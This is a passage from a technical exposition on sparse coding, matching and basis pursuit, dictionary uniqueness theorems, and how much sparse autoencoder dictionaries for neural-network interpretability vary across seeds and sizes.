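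*Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) fixes this by using least squares to recalculate the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far each time it adds a new one. At the second step, with the click and the constant vector both chosen, this gives coefficients of 7 and 6. For any finite dictionary, the method finishes in no more steps than there are atoms, but each step takes more computation. With a dictionary of 351 wavelets, Pati and colleagues found that the orthogonal variant took three to eight times as much computation as the original to reach a given error on one signal. On another signal, a combination of just three atoms, the original took about 20 times as much computation as the orthogonal variant.

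Orthogonal matching pursuit recalculates its coefficients at every step, but this doesn't undo a bad choice of atom. Chen and colleagues describe a dictionary for signals of 1,024 samples in which the first ten atoms are clicks at the first ten samples. Each of the other 1,014 atoms is a mixture of the test signal with a click at one of the remaining samples. The test signal is spread equally over the first ten samples, so the ten clicks describe it exactly, and no other exact description exists because the dictionary is a (non-orthogonal) basis. Scaled to length one, the signal has an inner product of 0.32 with each of those clicks and 0.45 with each mixture. The mixtures also have larger inner products with the remainder at every later step, so orthogonal matching pursuit selects all 1,014 of them before any of the ten clicks.

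### Least sum of absolute values

Searching directly for the description with the fewest atoms is usually infeasible, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten atoms from 1,024. Chen and colleagues' basis pursuit instead minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while still requiring exact reconstruction. For the signal g₁, that sum is |2/3 + t| + 2|t − 1/3|. It falls as t rises from −2/3 to 1/3 and then increases, so the minimum is at t = 1/3, which gives the coefficients (1, 0, 0). The graph of the sum is made of straight pieces that meet where some coefficient reaches zero, so its minimum is at one of those points. The sum of squares, 2/3 + 3t², is a smooth curve with its minimum at t = 0, where none of the coefficients is zero.

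Basis pursuit can be written as a linear programme, the problem of minimising a weighted sum of nonnegative variables subject to linear equations. Each coefficient is written as u − v, with u and v both nonnegative, and the programme minimises the sum of all the u's and v's. By a standard result on linear programmes, some solution has no more nonzero coefficients than the signal has samples. The atoms in that solution usually form a basis, hence the method's name. The simplex algorithm, one way to solve the problem, starts from a full basis and swaps atoms as long as the sum falls, whereas matching pursuit starts with no atoms and only adds them. The best-basis search with the L1 norm minimises the same sum, but only over orthonormal bases.

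For (10, 3, 3, 3), the description with 6 on the constant vector and 7 on the click has coefficients whose absolute values sum to 13, compared with 19 for the samples and 17.95 for the Haar basis. No description has a smaller sum, and the theory of linear programmes gives a short proof. Let y = (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), whose inner product with each of the eight atoms is at most 1 in magnitude. If some coefficients build the signal, its inner product with y is the sum of each coefficient times its atom's inner product with y, so it can't exceed the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The signal's inner product with y is 10 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 13, so that sum is at least 13 for every description.

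The result depends on the lengths of the atoms. If g₁ is shortened to 0.4 of its length, describing the signal with g₁ alone takes a coefficient of 2.5. Basis pursuit then selects (0, −1, −1), whose absolute values sum to 2. The description switches from the first atom to the other two, even though the directions of the atoms and the signal are unchanged. SAE training usually fixes every atom at length one, a convention that settles such cases.

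### Where the rules disagree

Chen and colleagues compared the rules on synthetic signals. One of these signals, TwinSine, is the sum of two cosines whose frequencies are closer together than neighbouring frequencies in the ordinary Fourier basis. The dictionary contained cosines at four times the usual number of frequencies, including the two in the signal. The method of frames returned a broad, oscillating spread of frequencies in which the two could not be distinguished. Matching pursuit first chose a frequency between the two and then made a long series of alternating corrections, which made the signal look complicated. Basis pursuit found the two frequencies.

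Matching pursuit goes wrong here because an atom between the two correct ones can match their sum better than either of them does. Suppose the correct atoms have an inner product of 0.64 with each other, and each has an inner product of 0.9 with the middle atom. Their sum then has an inner product of 1.8 with the middle atom but only 1.64 with either correct one. Basis pursuit compares complete sets of coefficients, so it also includes the coefficients needed to correct for the middle atom.

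Another signal, Carbon, consists of six atoms: a click, a steady tone and four wavelet packets close together in time and frequency. The method of frames smeared it over all the atoms that overlapped these six. Matching pursuit handled the click and the tone fairly well but made mistakes on the four packets, and basis pursuit identified all six. Basis pursuit was usually slower. On a 1990s workstation, it took 7.5 seconds on TwinSine and 448 seconds on an imitation gong, compared with 0.67 and 51 for matching pursuit. But on a steady tone combined with one of varying pitch, it was faster (150 seconds compared with 183) and separated the two better.

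These tests favour basis pursuit in one respect. TwinSine and Carbon are built from a few atoms in the dictionary, so a rule's result can be checked against a correct short decomposition. Recorded sounds have no such known decomposition, and for the gong, Chen and colleagues claimed only that their method's picture of the decaying tone was somewhat easier to interpret by eye.

For noisy signals, they drop the requirement of exact reconstruction and minimise ½‖y − Φα‖² + λ(|α₁| + |α₂| + …), where y is the noisy signal, the columns of Φ are the atoms and α is the list of coefficients. In an orthonormal basis, this moves every coefficient towards zero by λ and sets those with magnitude below λ to exactly zero. With λ = 2, the noisy step (6, 4, −5, −4) from the earlier denoising example keeps the same single Haar coefficient as under plain thresholding, but reduced from 9.5 to 7.5. This shrinkage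 leaves an error energy of 6.25, compared with 3 for the original noise.

The SAE loss has the same form, but an SAE also learns the atoms, and its encoder computes nonnegative coefficients in one pass instead of searching for the best ones. (Some SAEs use matching pursuit as the encoder.)

### Choosing the dictionary and choosing the coefficients

An orthonormal basis determines a signal's coefficients, but with an overcomplete frame the engineer has to choose both a dictionary and a rule for selecting coefficients within it. Changing the dictionary alone can change the result. Chen and colleagues removed noise from two signals with the same rule and different dictionaries. A dictionary of sudden jumps worked very well on a signal made of flat blocks but left distracting stairsteps on a smooth curve with a sharp point. A dictionary that combined tapered jumps with wavelets did better on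 the curve.

Chen and colleagues saw basis pursuit as a way to discover the right basis for a kind of data, "rather than imposing our own opinion". Their evidence was an experiment in which Huo used a related method to break down an image with a dictionary of wavelets and edgelets (short line segments). The edgelets carried the parts that people could recognise, so Chen and colleagues concluded that in a certain sense images are not made of wavelets. The experiment showed that edgelets did better than wavelets when both were available. But a dictionary with a third kind of atom, or a rule other than the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, might have given a different answer, so the result still depended on Huo's choices.

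With activation vectors, the rule for choosing coefficients can change which features researchers conclude are present, because they interpret a nonzero coefficient as meaning that a feature is present. Suppose g₁, g₂ and g₃ were three feature directions and the activation vector were g₁. Requiring nonnegative coefficients would exclude (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (0, −1, −1) but would still allow both (1, 0, 0), which means one feature is present, and (2, 1, 1), which means all three are. The three directions and the activation vector don't determine which of these to choose, but a preference for few atoms or small coefficients selects (1, 0, 0).

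## When only one sparse representation exists

In the three-vector frame, preferring few atoms was enough to pick (1, 0, 0) from the infinitely many descriptions of g₁. The same preference can leave ties. In the dictionary that pools the four sample vectors with the four Haar vectors, no single atom describes the signal (1, 1, 0, 0), but four pairs do. The first two sample vectors are one pair, and the Haar vectors (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 are another. The other two pairs combine (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 with either the first or the second sample vector. Whether ties can happen depends on how the atoms are related and how many of them a signal uses.

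### Spark and coherence

Atoms are linearly dependent if some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, equals the zero signal. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent set. The three-vector frame has a spark of 3, because g₁ + g₂ + g₃ = 0 and no two of the vectors are parallel. The pooled dictionary also has a spark of 3, because (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 is a combination of the first two sample vectors.

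Every signal built from at most m atoms has only one description that short if, and only if, m is less than half the spark. In *Greed is Good*, Tropp credits this result to Gribonval and Nielsen and to Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. To prove it, suppose a signal has two different descriptions with at most m atoms each. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2m atoms that adds up to zero, which is impossible if the spark is larger than 2m. Conversely, if the spark is 2m or less, take a combination of the atoms in the smallest dependent set that adds up to zero, and move some of its terms to the other side of the equation so that each side has at most m. The two sides are then different descriptions of the same signal.

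The pooled dictionary therefore guarantees uniqueness only for descriptions with one atom. Some longer descriptions are still unique, but this doesn't follow from the spark alone. For example, the only two-atom description of (10, 3, 3, 3) uses the constant vector and the click.

Finding the spark of a large dictionary means checking very many sets of atoms for dependence. The mutual coherence, μ, is much easier to compute. For atoms of length one, it is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Suppose a weighted sum of s atoms is zero, and let c be the weight with the largest magnitude. The inner product of the sum with that weight's atom is c plus s − 1 other terms, none larger than μ|c| in magnitude. These terms can cancel c only if (s − 1)μ is at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and if a description uses fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) atoms, every other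 description uses more. Tropp proved that basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both find this description, even though neither searches directly for the fewest atoms.

### A tie between spikes and sinusoids

For signals of 16 samples, a dictionary can combine 16 spikes (the sample vectors) with 16 sinusoids (the Fourier vectors). Each spike has an inner product of magnitude 1/4 with each sinusoid, so μ = 1/4, and the coherence bound guarantees that a representation using at most two atoms is the only one that sparse.

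*Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases* (Elad and Bruckstein, 2002) uses an uncertainty principle to give a better guarantee for a pair of orthonormal bases. Suppose a signal of energy 1 can be written as a combination of p spikes and also as a combination of q sinusoids. The squares of the q sinusoid coefficients add up to 1, so the absolute values of those coefficients add up to at most √q. Each spike coefficient is the inner product of the signal with that spike, so its absolute value is at most μ√q. The squares of the p spike coefficients also add up to 1, so pqμ² must be at least 1. With 16 samples, μ is 1/4, so pq is at least 16 and p + q is at least 8. The spark is therefore at least 8, and a signal has at most one description with three or fewer atoms.

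A signal built from four atoms can have a second, equally sparse description. For example, a signal with a spike of height 1 at every fourth sample is also the sum, with coefficients of 1, of four sinusoids: the constant, the fastest alternation, and the two complex vectors that make up an oscillation with a period of four samples. In both descriptions, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 4. Every weighted average of the two has the same sum, and no description has a smaller one, so basis pursuit, which minimizes this sum, doesn't single out either description. Sparsity therefore can't show whether four spikes or four sinusoids produced the signal, although Elad and Bruckstein hoped that sparse descriptions would help explain the processes that generate signals.

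Doubling the height of the first spike breaks the tie. Describing the signal with sinusoids alone then takes all 16, and the four spikes become the only description with four atoms.

### Dictionaries the size of a network's

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million feature directions, some directions must overlap. The Welch bound, a lower limit on the coherence of N atoms in d dimensions, is the square root of (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). Here it is 0.0156, so even the best possible arrangement of a million atoms guarantees uniqueness only up to 32 active atoms. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 atoms on 4,096-dimensional text embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text) and allowed 128 active atoms per text, while the guarantee for a dictionary of that size covers at most 33.

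Learned dictionaries are usually much further from the ideal arrangement. A single pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.7 limits the guarantee to representations that use one atom, however well separated the rest are. Tropp calls coherence "a blunt instrument" for this reason and proposes cumulative coherence, which adds up the m largest inner products between one atom and the others. In his example, neighbouring atoms in a sequence have an inner product of 1/5, atoms two places apart 1/25, and so on. For this dictionary, coherence guarantees uniqueness for representations of up to two atoms, while cumulative coherence guarantees it for any finite number.

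These guarantees cover the worst signal, and typical cases are much better. If the million directions are random, then with probability one no 4,096 of them are dependent, so the spark is 4,097 and every description with up to 2,048 atoms is unique. If the coefficients are random as well, the limit rises to 4,095. Among the signals that a given set of atoms can build, those that another set no larger can also build form a lower-dimensional subspace. There are finitely many such subspaces, so random coefficients have probability zero of producing a signal in any of them. This is why the tie between spikes and sinusoids disappeared when one spike changed height.

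Even with exact uniqueness of this kind, two different sparse representations can give almost the same signal. A more robust condition is that, for some fixed γ above zero, the length of any combination of up to 2k atoms is at least γ times the length of its coefficient vector. Random dictionaries of N atoms very probably meet this condition if d is at least Ck ln(N/k), where C is a constant. With k = 128 and a million atoms, k ln(N/k) is about 1,150, so 4,096 dimensions are enough if C is no more than about 3.5. In the simulations in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) also found typical behaviour far better than their worst-case bounds.

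It is unclear how far these results apply to a network, because its feature directions are learned rather than random. Peng and colleagues note that several researchers have found clusters of similar atoms for related concepts, such as places in San Francisco. They suspect that the clusters appear because the SAEs are too small or too sparse. If so, the network's own directions may be better separated than the atoms.

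### Learning the dictionary from data

So far, we have assumed the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it. One activation vector cannot determine a dictionary, because the vector itself could be an atom. A large collection of vectors sometimes can, up to the order and scale of the atoms.

If every vector uses one atom, the vectors lie on lines through the origin, and each line gives an atom. If every vector uses two atoms, the vectors lie on planes. Data that fill only one plane don't determine its two atoms, because any two independent directions in the plane span it. With more planes, the atoms can be found where the planes meet. If there are five atoms in four dimensions and any four of them are linearly independent, two planes that share an atom meet along that atom's line, and two planes that share none meet only at the origin. Data that fill all ten planes therefore determine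 the five atoms.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved a general theorem of this kind for m atoms with exactly k in use per vector. The theorem requires that

- the spark is greater than 2k;
- every possible set of k atoms occurs in at least k + 1 vectors;
- any k + 1 vectors that use the same atoms span k dimensions, and any k + 1 vectors that don't all use the same atoms span k + 1.

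Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed most of the conditions that a rival dictionary and its coefficients had to meet. If the true dictionary has a spark greater than 2k and the data are varied enough, every dictionary of m atoms that reproduces the data with at most k atoms per vector is the true one, up to the order and scale of its atoms.

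The proof starts from data in which each set of k atoms occurs many times, in varying proportions. A rival dictionary has only a limited number of k-atom sets, so some k vectors from one true set must share a rival set, and the two sets must then span the same space. Doing this for every set gives a complete correspondence between the two families of spaces, from which a separate lemma recovers the atoms. The number of vectors needed for this construction is k times the square of the number of possible sets. If the coefficients are random, k + 1 vectors per set are enough with probability one.

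These numbers grow quickly. With 4,096 atoms, the size of the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, and three in use at a time, k + 1 vectors per set comes to about 46 billion. They trained on 8 billion. The theorems only give sufficient amounts of data, though, so less may be enough. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) shows that the number of different sets in the data need only grow polynomially. It also shows that some or all of the atoms can be recovered from noisy data even if the dictionary fails the spark condition or the learner assumes too many atoms.

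Hillar and Sommer also cite an experiment in which researchers compressed patches of natural images to half their size with a random matrix and learned a dictionary from the result. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating the learned coefficients with the original patches produced the small striped patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed images. The random matrix had scrambled the atoms, but dictionary learning could still recover the sparse coefficients.

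### Competitors with fewer atoms

Hillar and Sommer compare dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same limit on how many each vector may use. SAE researchers know neither number, so Peng and colleagues considered competitors of other sizes. Their first theorem assumes that a model represents every input x exactly as f(x) = Az(x), and makes these further assumptions:

- A has M atoms of length one. The coefficients z(x) are nonnegative, and at most K of them are nonzero for any input. K is called the description length.
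- For any list v with at most 2K nonzero entries, Av is at least γ times as long as v, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The spark is therefore greater than 2K.
- z is K-rich. For every set of K atoms, some inputs use only atoms from that set, and their coefficient lists do not all fit into a finite number of proper subspaces of the K-dimensional space of possible lists.
- The competitor has M′ atoms and description length K′. It also has atoms of length one and nonnegative coefficients, meets the condition on γ for lists with up to 2K′ nonzero entries, and reproduces f(x) exactly for every input.

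Under these assumptions, K′ cannot be smaller than K. If the competitor has the same number of atoms and the same description length, it is the same dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer atoms, K′ is at least 2K. The theorem allows competitors with more atoms, such as a copy of A with extra atoms that no input uses.

Suppose every activation vector is a positive multiple of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1)/√2. With these three vectors as atoms, each activation vector needs only one coefficient. The first two atoms alone still describe every activation vector exactly, but those along (1, 1) need two coefficients.

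The factor of two comes from the spark. If a competitor drops one atom, a combination of the others must replace it. Every set of 2K or fewer atoms is linearly independent, so that combination needs at least 2K atoms. The harder part of the proof, which follows, deals with competitors whose atoms are all new.

1. Take any K of the original atoms. Each input that uses only these atoms has a description in the competitor with at most K′ atoms. There are finitely many sets of K′ competitor atoms, and because z is K-rich, one of those sets must be able to build everything that the K original atoms can build. This already shows that K′ is at least K.
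2. If the two dictionaries match in size and description length, the spaces spanned by corresponding sets are equal. Two original sets that share one atom span spaces that meet along that atom's line. The corresponding competitor sets must meet along the same line, so they share the same atom.
3. If the competitor is smaller, suppose for contradiction that K′ is less than 2K. Link each original atom to the competitor atoms that build it. Any 2K or fewer original atoms are independent, so together they link to at least as many competitor atoms as there are of them. By step 1, any K or fewer link to at most K′ competitor atoms, which is fewer than 2K.
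4. Peng and colleagues prove a new lemma that these two facts about small sets imply the same for sets of every size, namely that any set of original atoms links to at least as many competitor atoms. By Hall's marriage theorem, each original atom can then have a different competitor atom as its partner. So the competitor has at least M atoms, which contradicts its being smaller.

Peng and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for almost every choice of atom directions and can be much larger than 2K. In 4,096 dimensions, a competitor that has 10 percent fewer atoms than the original, but still more than 4,096, needs a description length of at least 411. They proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions. They reviewed the proofs and published versions checked by the proof-verification program Lean.

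### Dictionaries that are too small

In practice, an SAE probably has fewer atoms than the network has features, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem covers this case. It applies to a learned dictionary with m < M atoms and the same description length K as the original, provided its average squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest that any such dictionary can reach.

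Each input must also use exactly K atoms. Whenever one atom is active, each other atom must have at least some fixed probability of being inactive. For each set of active atoms, the coefficients must be spread from 0 to 1 without large gaps or concentrations.

Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all but the m most common atoms. The theorem guarantees that the learned dictionary recovers every atom for which pᵢ is at least a constant times T(m). Recovery means that some learned atom points in nearly the same direction and some latent is active on nearly the same inputs. A larger dictionary has a smaller T(m), so it should recover every atom that a smaller one is guaranteed to recover, and more. Peng and colleagues tested this on SAEs of different sizes and found that many atoms recurred.

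The guarantee is weak: if the probability of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms the theorem covers grows only as the square root of m. The constant is a bigger problem, because the main lemma applies only when the squared reconstruction error is below a limit that the proof sets at less than 10⁻²⁹⁰⁰ for K = 32. A better proof might improve the constant enormously, and in Peng and colleagues' simulations SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. For now, the theorem gives a reason to expect SAEs to recover common features first, but no usable estimate of how many they will recover.

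### Do activations meet the assumptions?

Exact sparsity is a strong assumption. Tropp notes that a random signal has, with probability one, no exact description with fewer atoms than dimensions. If a layer had an exact sparse dictionary, that would therefore be a remarkable fact about the network. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers might take the strength of their uniqueness theorem as evidence against the assumption behind it.

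Noise matters less if activations are very sparse. Suppose two descriptions with at most m atoms each come within a distance ε of the same noisy vector. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov's argument shows that their coefficient lists differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − (2m − 1)μ). For the best possible arrangement of a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 2.8ε with 16 active atoms and 15ε with 32. The coefficients are therefore quite stable when descriptions are very sparse, but they lose this stability as m approaches the uniqueness bound.

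Richness is the least realistic of the assumptions. With a million atoms and K = 32, there are more than 10¹⁵⁶ sets of atoms, and the theorem needs inputs for every one. Many features also can't occur independently. A text in Quebec French, for instance, is always in French. Let a be the atom for French, with coefficient s, and let b be the atom for Quebec French, with coefficient t. Then

sa + tb = (s + λt)a + t(b − λa)

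for any λ. If λ is zero or positive, the right-hand side has nonnegative coefficients and uses no more atoms than the left, so the data cannot determine the direction b. The two descriptions do agree on which texts are French and which are Quebec French. Peng and colleagues use this identity to explain why, for features in a hierarchy, their theory recovers when each one is active but not its exact direction.

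The L1 penalty also favours a particular wrong answer, in which atoms are merged. Suppose a and b are orthogonal and each has strength 1 in a text in Quebec French. The penalty is 2 if the text is described with both atoms, but √2 if it is described with a single merged atom, (a + b)/√2. Dorrell (2026) showed more generally, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, that an optimal dictionary for this penalty never contains a latent that is active only when another one is. An SAE trained with this penalty can therefore miss a hierarchy that exists in the network.

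Even when the best dictionary is unique, training may not find it. Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to any learning method that reproduces the data within the sparsity limit, but an SAE may never meet that condition because it encodes in one pass and trains gradually. Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* studies when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the quantity that K-SVD, a widely used learning algorithm, minimises. At a local minimum, small changes to the dictionary make the fit worse, but the algorithm could still stop at a different local minimum.

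### Uniqueness that depends only on the data

These theorems also depend on which kinds of explanation they allow. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a minimal example with two equally common activation values, u and v. In one explanation, two concepts are equally common, and one always produces u while the other always produces v. In another, one concept occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a second concept occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data but differ on which concept is present when the value is v. Squires and Ravikumar conclude that uniqueness requires restricting the class of explanations. Requiring sparse linear combinations is one such restriction, which researchers choose before they look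 at the data.

Neither this choice nor the theorems depend on what a network does with its activations. Hillar and Sommer did consider a receiver, a brain region that gets its input from another region through a small number of neurons. But in their account the receiving region recovers the original sparse code by doing dictionary learning itself, so it is in the same position as a researcher with the same data.

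Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and that its activation vectors are all positive multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1). If each vector must be represented with one atom, these two directions are the only possible dictionary of two atoms. This holds even if the next layer uses only the sum and difference of the two numbers, or ignores the second number. If the inputs are instead chosen so that the two numbers are always equal, the sparsest dictionary has a single atom, (1, 1)/√2, even though the network's weights are unchanged and the later layers compute the same function.

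## Sparse autoencoders and how much their dictionaries vary

The uniqueness theorems assume ideal data and a learner that always finds the best dictionary. Real activations may not meet the conditions on the data, and even if they do, an SAE may not find the best dictionary. Researchers have therefore trained SAEs that differ in one respect, such as size or random starting weights, and compared the atoms they learn.

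### From sparse coding to SAEs

SAEs descend from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field introduced in 1996 as an account of vision. They learned a dictionary for small patches of natural images while penalising the use of many atoms. The atoms came out as small striped patterns, much like the patterns of light that excite simple cells, a type of neuron in the visual cortex. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the sparse coding objective as

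loss = ‖x − Dα‖² + λ(|α₁| + |α₂| + …)

summed over all the patches x, where the columns of D are the atoms and α is a patch's list of coefficients. Training alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, it solves for the best coefficients of each patch, which is the noisy version of basis pursuit. With the coefficients fixed, it adjusts the atoms to reduce the squared error, keeping each at length one.

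SAEs kept the overcomplete dictionary learned from data and left this objective almost unchanged. The main technical change is a one-pass encoder that replaces the separate optimisation for every vector, which makes it practical to train on billions of activation vectors.

The aim also changed, from tasks with a measurable result, such as restoring damaged images, which is mostly what engineers use learned dictionaries for, to finding the atoms themselves, which SAE researchers mostly want as candidates for a network's features. If two training runs give different dictionaries that work equally well, the difference doesn't matter for restoring images, but anyone who reads the atoms as a list of what a network represents has to explain it.

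### The amortisation gap

An encoder trained to compute coefficients in one pass may produce worse ones than a full search would. O'Neill and Klindt call the difference the amortisation gap. They prove that the gap cannot be zero if there are more atoms than dimensions and each activation vector uses up to K atoms, with K at least 2. This holds even when a full search could recover the coefficients exactly.

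The three vectors at 120 degrees from the section on frames show that a sparse autoencoder's encoder may be unable to recover an activation's coefficients even when they are unique. Suppose every activation vector h combines at most two of g₁, g₂ and g₃ with nonnegative coefficients. Each h then has only one such description, because any other description adds the same constant to all three coefficients, which makes one of them negative or all three positive. The latent for g₁ computes ReLU(⟨w, h⟩ + a) for some weights w and offset a, and it should output 1 for g₁, g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + g₃. The ReLU doesn't change positive values, so ⟨w, h⟩ + a must equal 1 for all three, which gives ⟨w, g₂⟩ = ⟨w, g₃⟩ = 0. Since g₁ = −g₂ − g₃, ⟨w, g₁⟩ is also 0, so a must be 1. The latent then outputs 1 for every activation vector, including g₂, for which it should output 0.

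To measure the gap, O'Neill and Klindt generated 8-dimensional vectors, each combining 3 of 16 known atoms, and trained encoders to predict the known coefficients. Encoders with a hidden layer consistently did better than the standard SAE encoder, and widening the hidden layer improved them further. O'Neill and Klindt also trained several kinds of encoder on GPT-2 activations and found the latents about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

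A smaller gap may not always be better. Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder could find features the network cannot access. O'Neill and Klindt instead judge an encoder by how well it recovers the true coefficients, which works for data where those coefficients are known.

### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the one-pass encoder with a fixed number of steps of matching pursuit, which subtracts each chosen atom before looking for the next. Training adjusts the atoms through all these steps. The encoder uses the atoms as its weights, so the model has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE.

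Subtracting at each step helps when atoms resemble one another. Suppose two unit-length atoms have an inner product of 0.9, and the activation vector equals the first. An encoder that computes both inner products at once and keeps the two largest gives coefficients of 1 and 0.9, so its reconstruction is almost twice as long as the original vector. Matching pursuit selects the first atom and subtracts it, which leaves a residual of zero, so the second atom's coefficient stays at zero. An ordinary SAE has separate encoder weights that can correct part of this error, but the theory guarantees one-pass recovery only when coherence is low. Costa and colleagues conclude that one-pass encoders favour dictionaries with nearly orthogonal atoms, even if the underlying concepts are not nearly orthogonal.

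They tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed the images better than four one-pass SAEs at every sparsity level. With 10 active atoms per image, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. The atoms in its dictionary were more alike overall, but the ones it chose for any one image were less alike.

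The dictionaries also looked different. The most frequently used atoms resembled whole digits in the SAE with an L1 penalty and pen strokes in the others. In the matching-pursuit SAE, the atoms with the largest average coefficients looked like idealised digits. The SAE selected these first and then refined them with strokes. "A seven" and "a horizontal stroke plus a slanted one" are both reasonable descriptions of the same image, and the encoder influenced which one the SAE learned. Matching pursuit can also introduce errors, as it did with the two close frequencies in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

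### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds, using the same activations in the same order for both.

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one). They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the atoms, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

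The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude. But it is still fairly loose, because a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and an atom that barely qualifies accounts for only 49 percent of its partner's energy.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one MLP layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on an MLP layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, an average of about 35 percent of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

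Many of the latents that were not shared still seemed meaningful. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and Paulo and Belrose scored how well the description predicted which texts activated it. Latents that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average. But one unshared latent, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have learned that the layer's activations could be decomposed using a latent like the first.

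Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap between seeds, and longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number k of the largest coefficients, even at the same sparsity. Earlier researchers had used smaller dictionaries and L1 penalties, which helps explain why they found more than 90 percent agreement between seeds on GPT-2. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had also reported that training was robust to a change of seed, which in their case changed both the training samples and the starting weights.

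Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the many local minima of the SAE loss, though they had expected different minima to share more features. Their result shows that ordinary training does not reliably produce the same dictionary, but not that the different dictionaries fit the activations equally well in the way two orthonormal bases do.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each latent in an SAE would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Removing an unstable latent made little difference, and unstable latents mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

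Although individual unstable latents did not recur across seeds, together they lay in subspaces that did. A subspace has many bases, just as the four-sample space has a sample, a Fourier and a Haar basis. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different bases for the same region of activation space. When data fill a plane evenly, there is no reason to prefer one pair of directions in it, so the variation in these regions might reflect a real freedom in choosing a basis. The variation could also arise because the regions contain definite features that are too rare for an SAE to find.

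### Changing the size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some dictionary size gives the right list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and also used two published SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B.

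Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE missed, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If adding it increases the error, the smaller SAE probably already represents the same information, which is then included twice. Such a latent can replace similar ones in the smaller SAE instead of being added to them. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they classified a latent as novel if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE.

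Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches had similarities of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing something, as well as describing some things more coarsely.

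Larger SAEs also had latents that resembled several latents of the smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with circles, squares and triangles that can each be red, green or blue. A dictionary of six atoms, one for each colour and shape, describes every object with two active latents. With nine atoms, one for each combination, each object needs only one active latent. Sparsity therefore favours a "blue square" latent over separate ones for "blue" and "square", much as the L1 penalty favoured merging the atoms for French and Quebec French.

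In this example, a single "blue square" atom can replace the separate blue and square atoms exactly only if their coefficients always have the same ratio. If the strengths of the blue and the square varied independently, no single atom could reproduce every blue square, and the nine-atom dictionary would lose accuracy. The richness assumption in Peng and colleagues' theorem requires this kind of independent variation.

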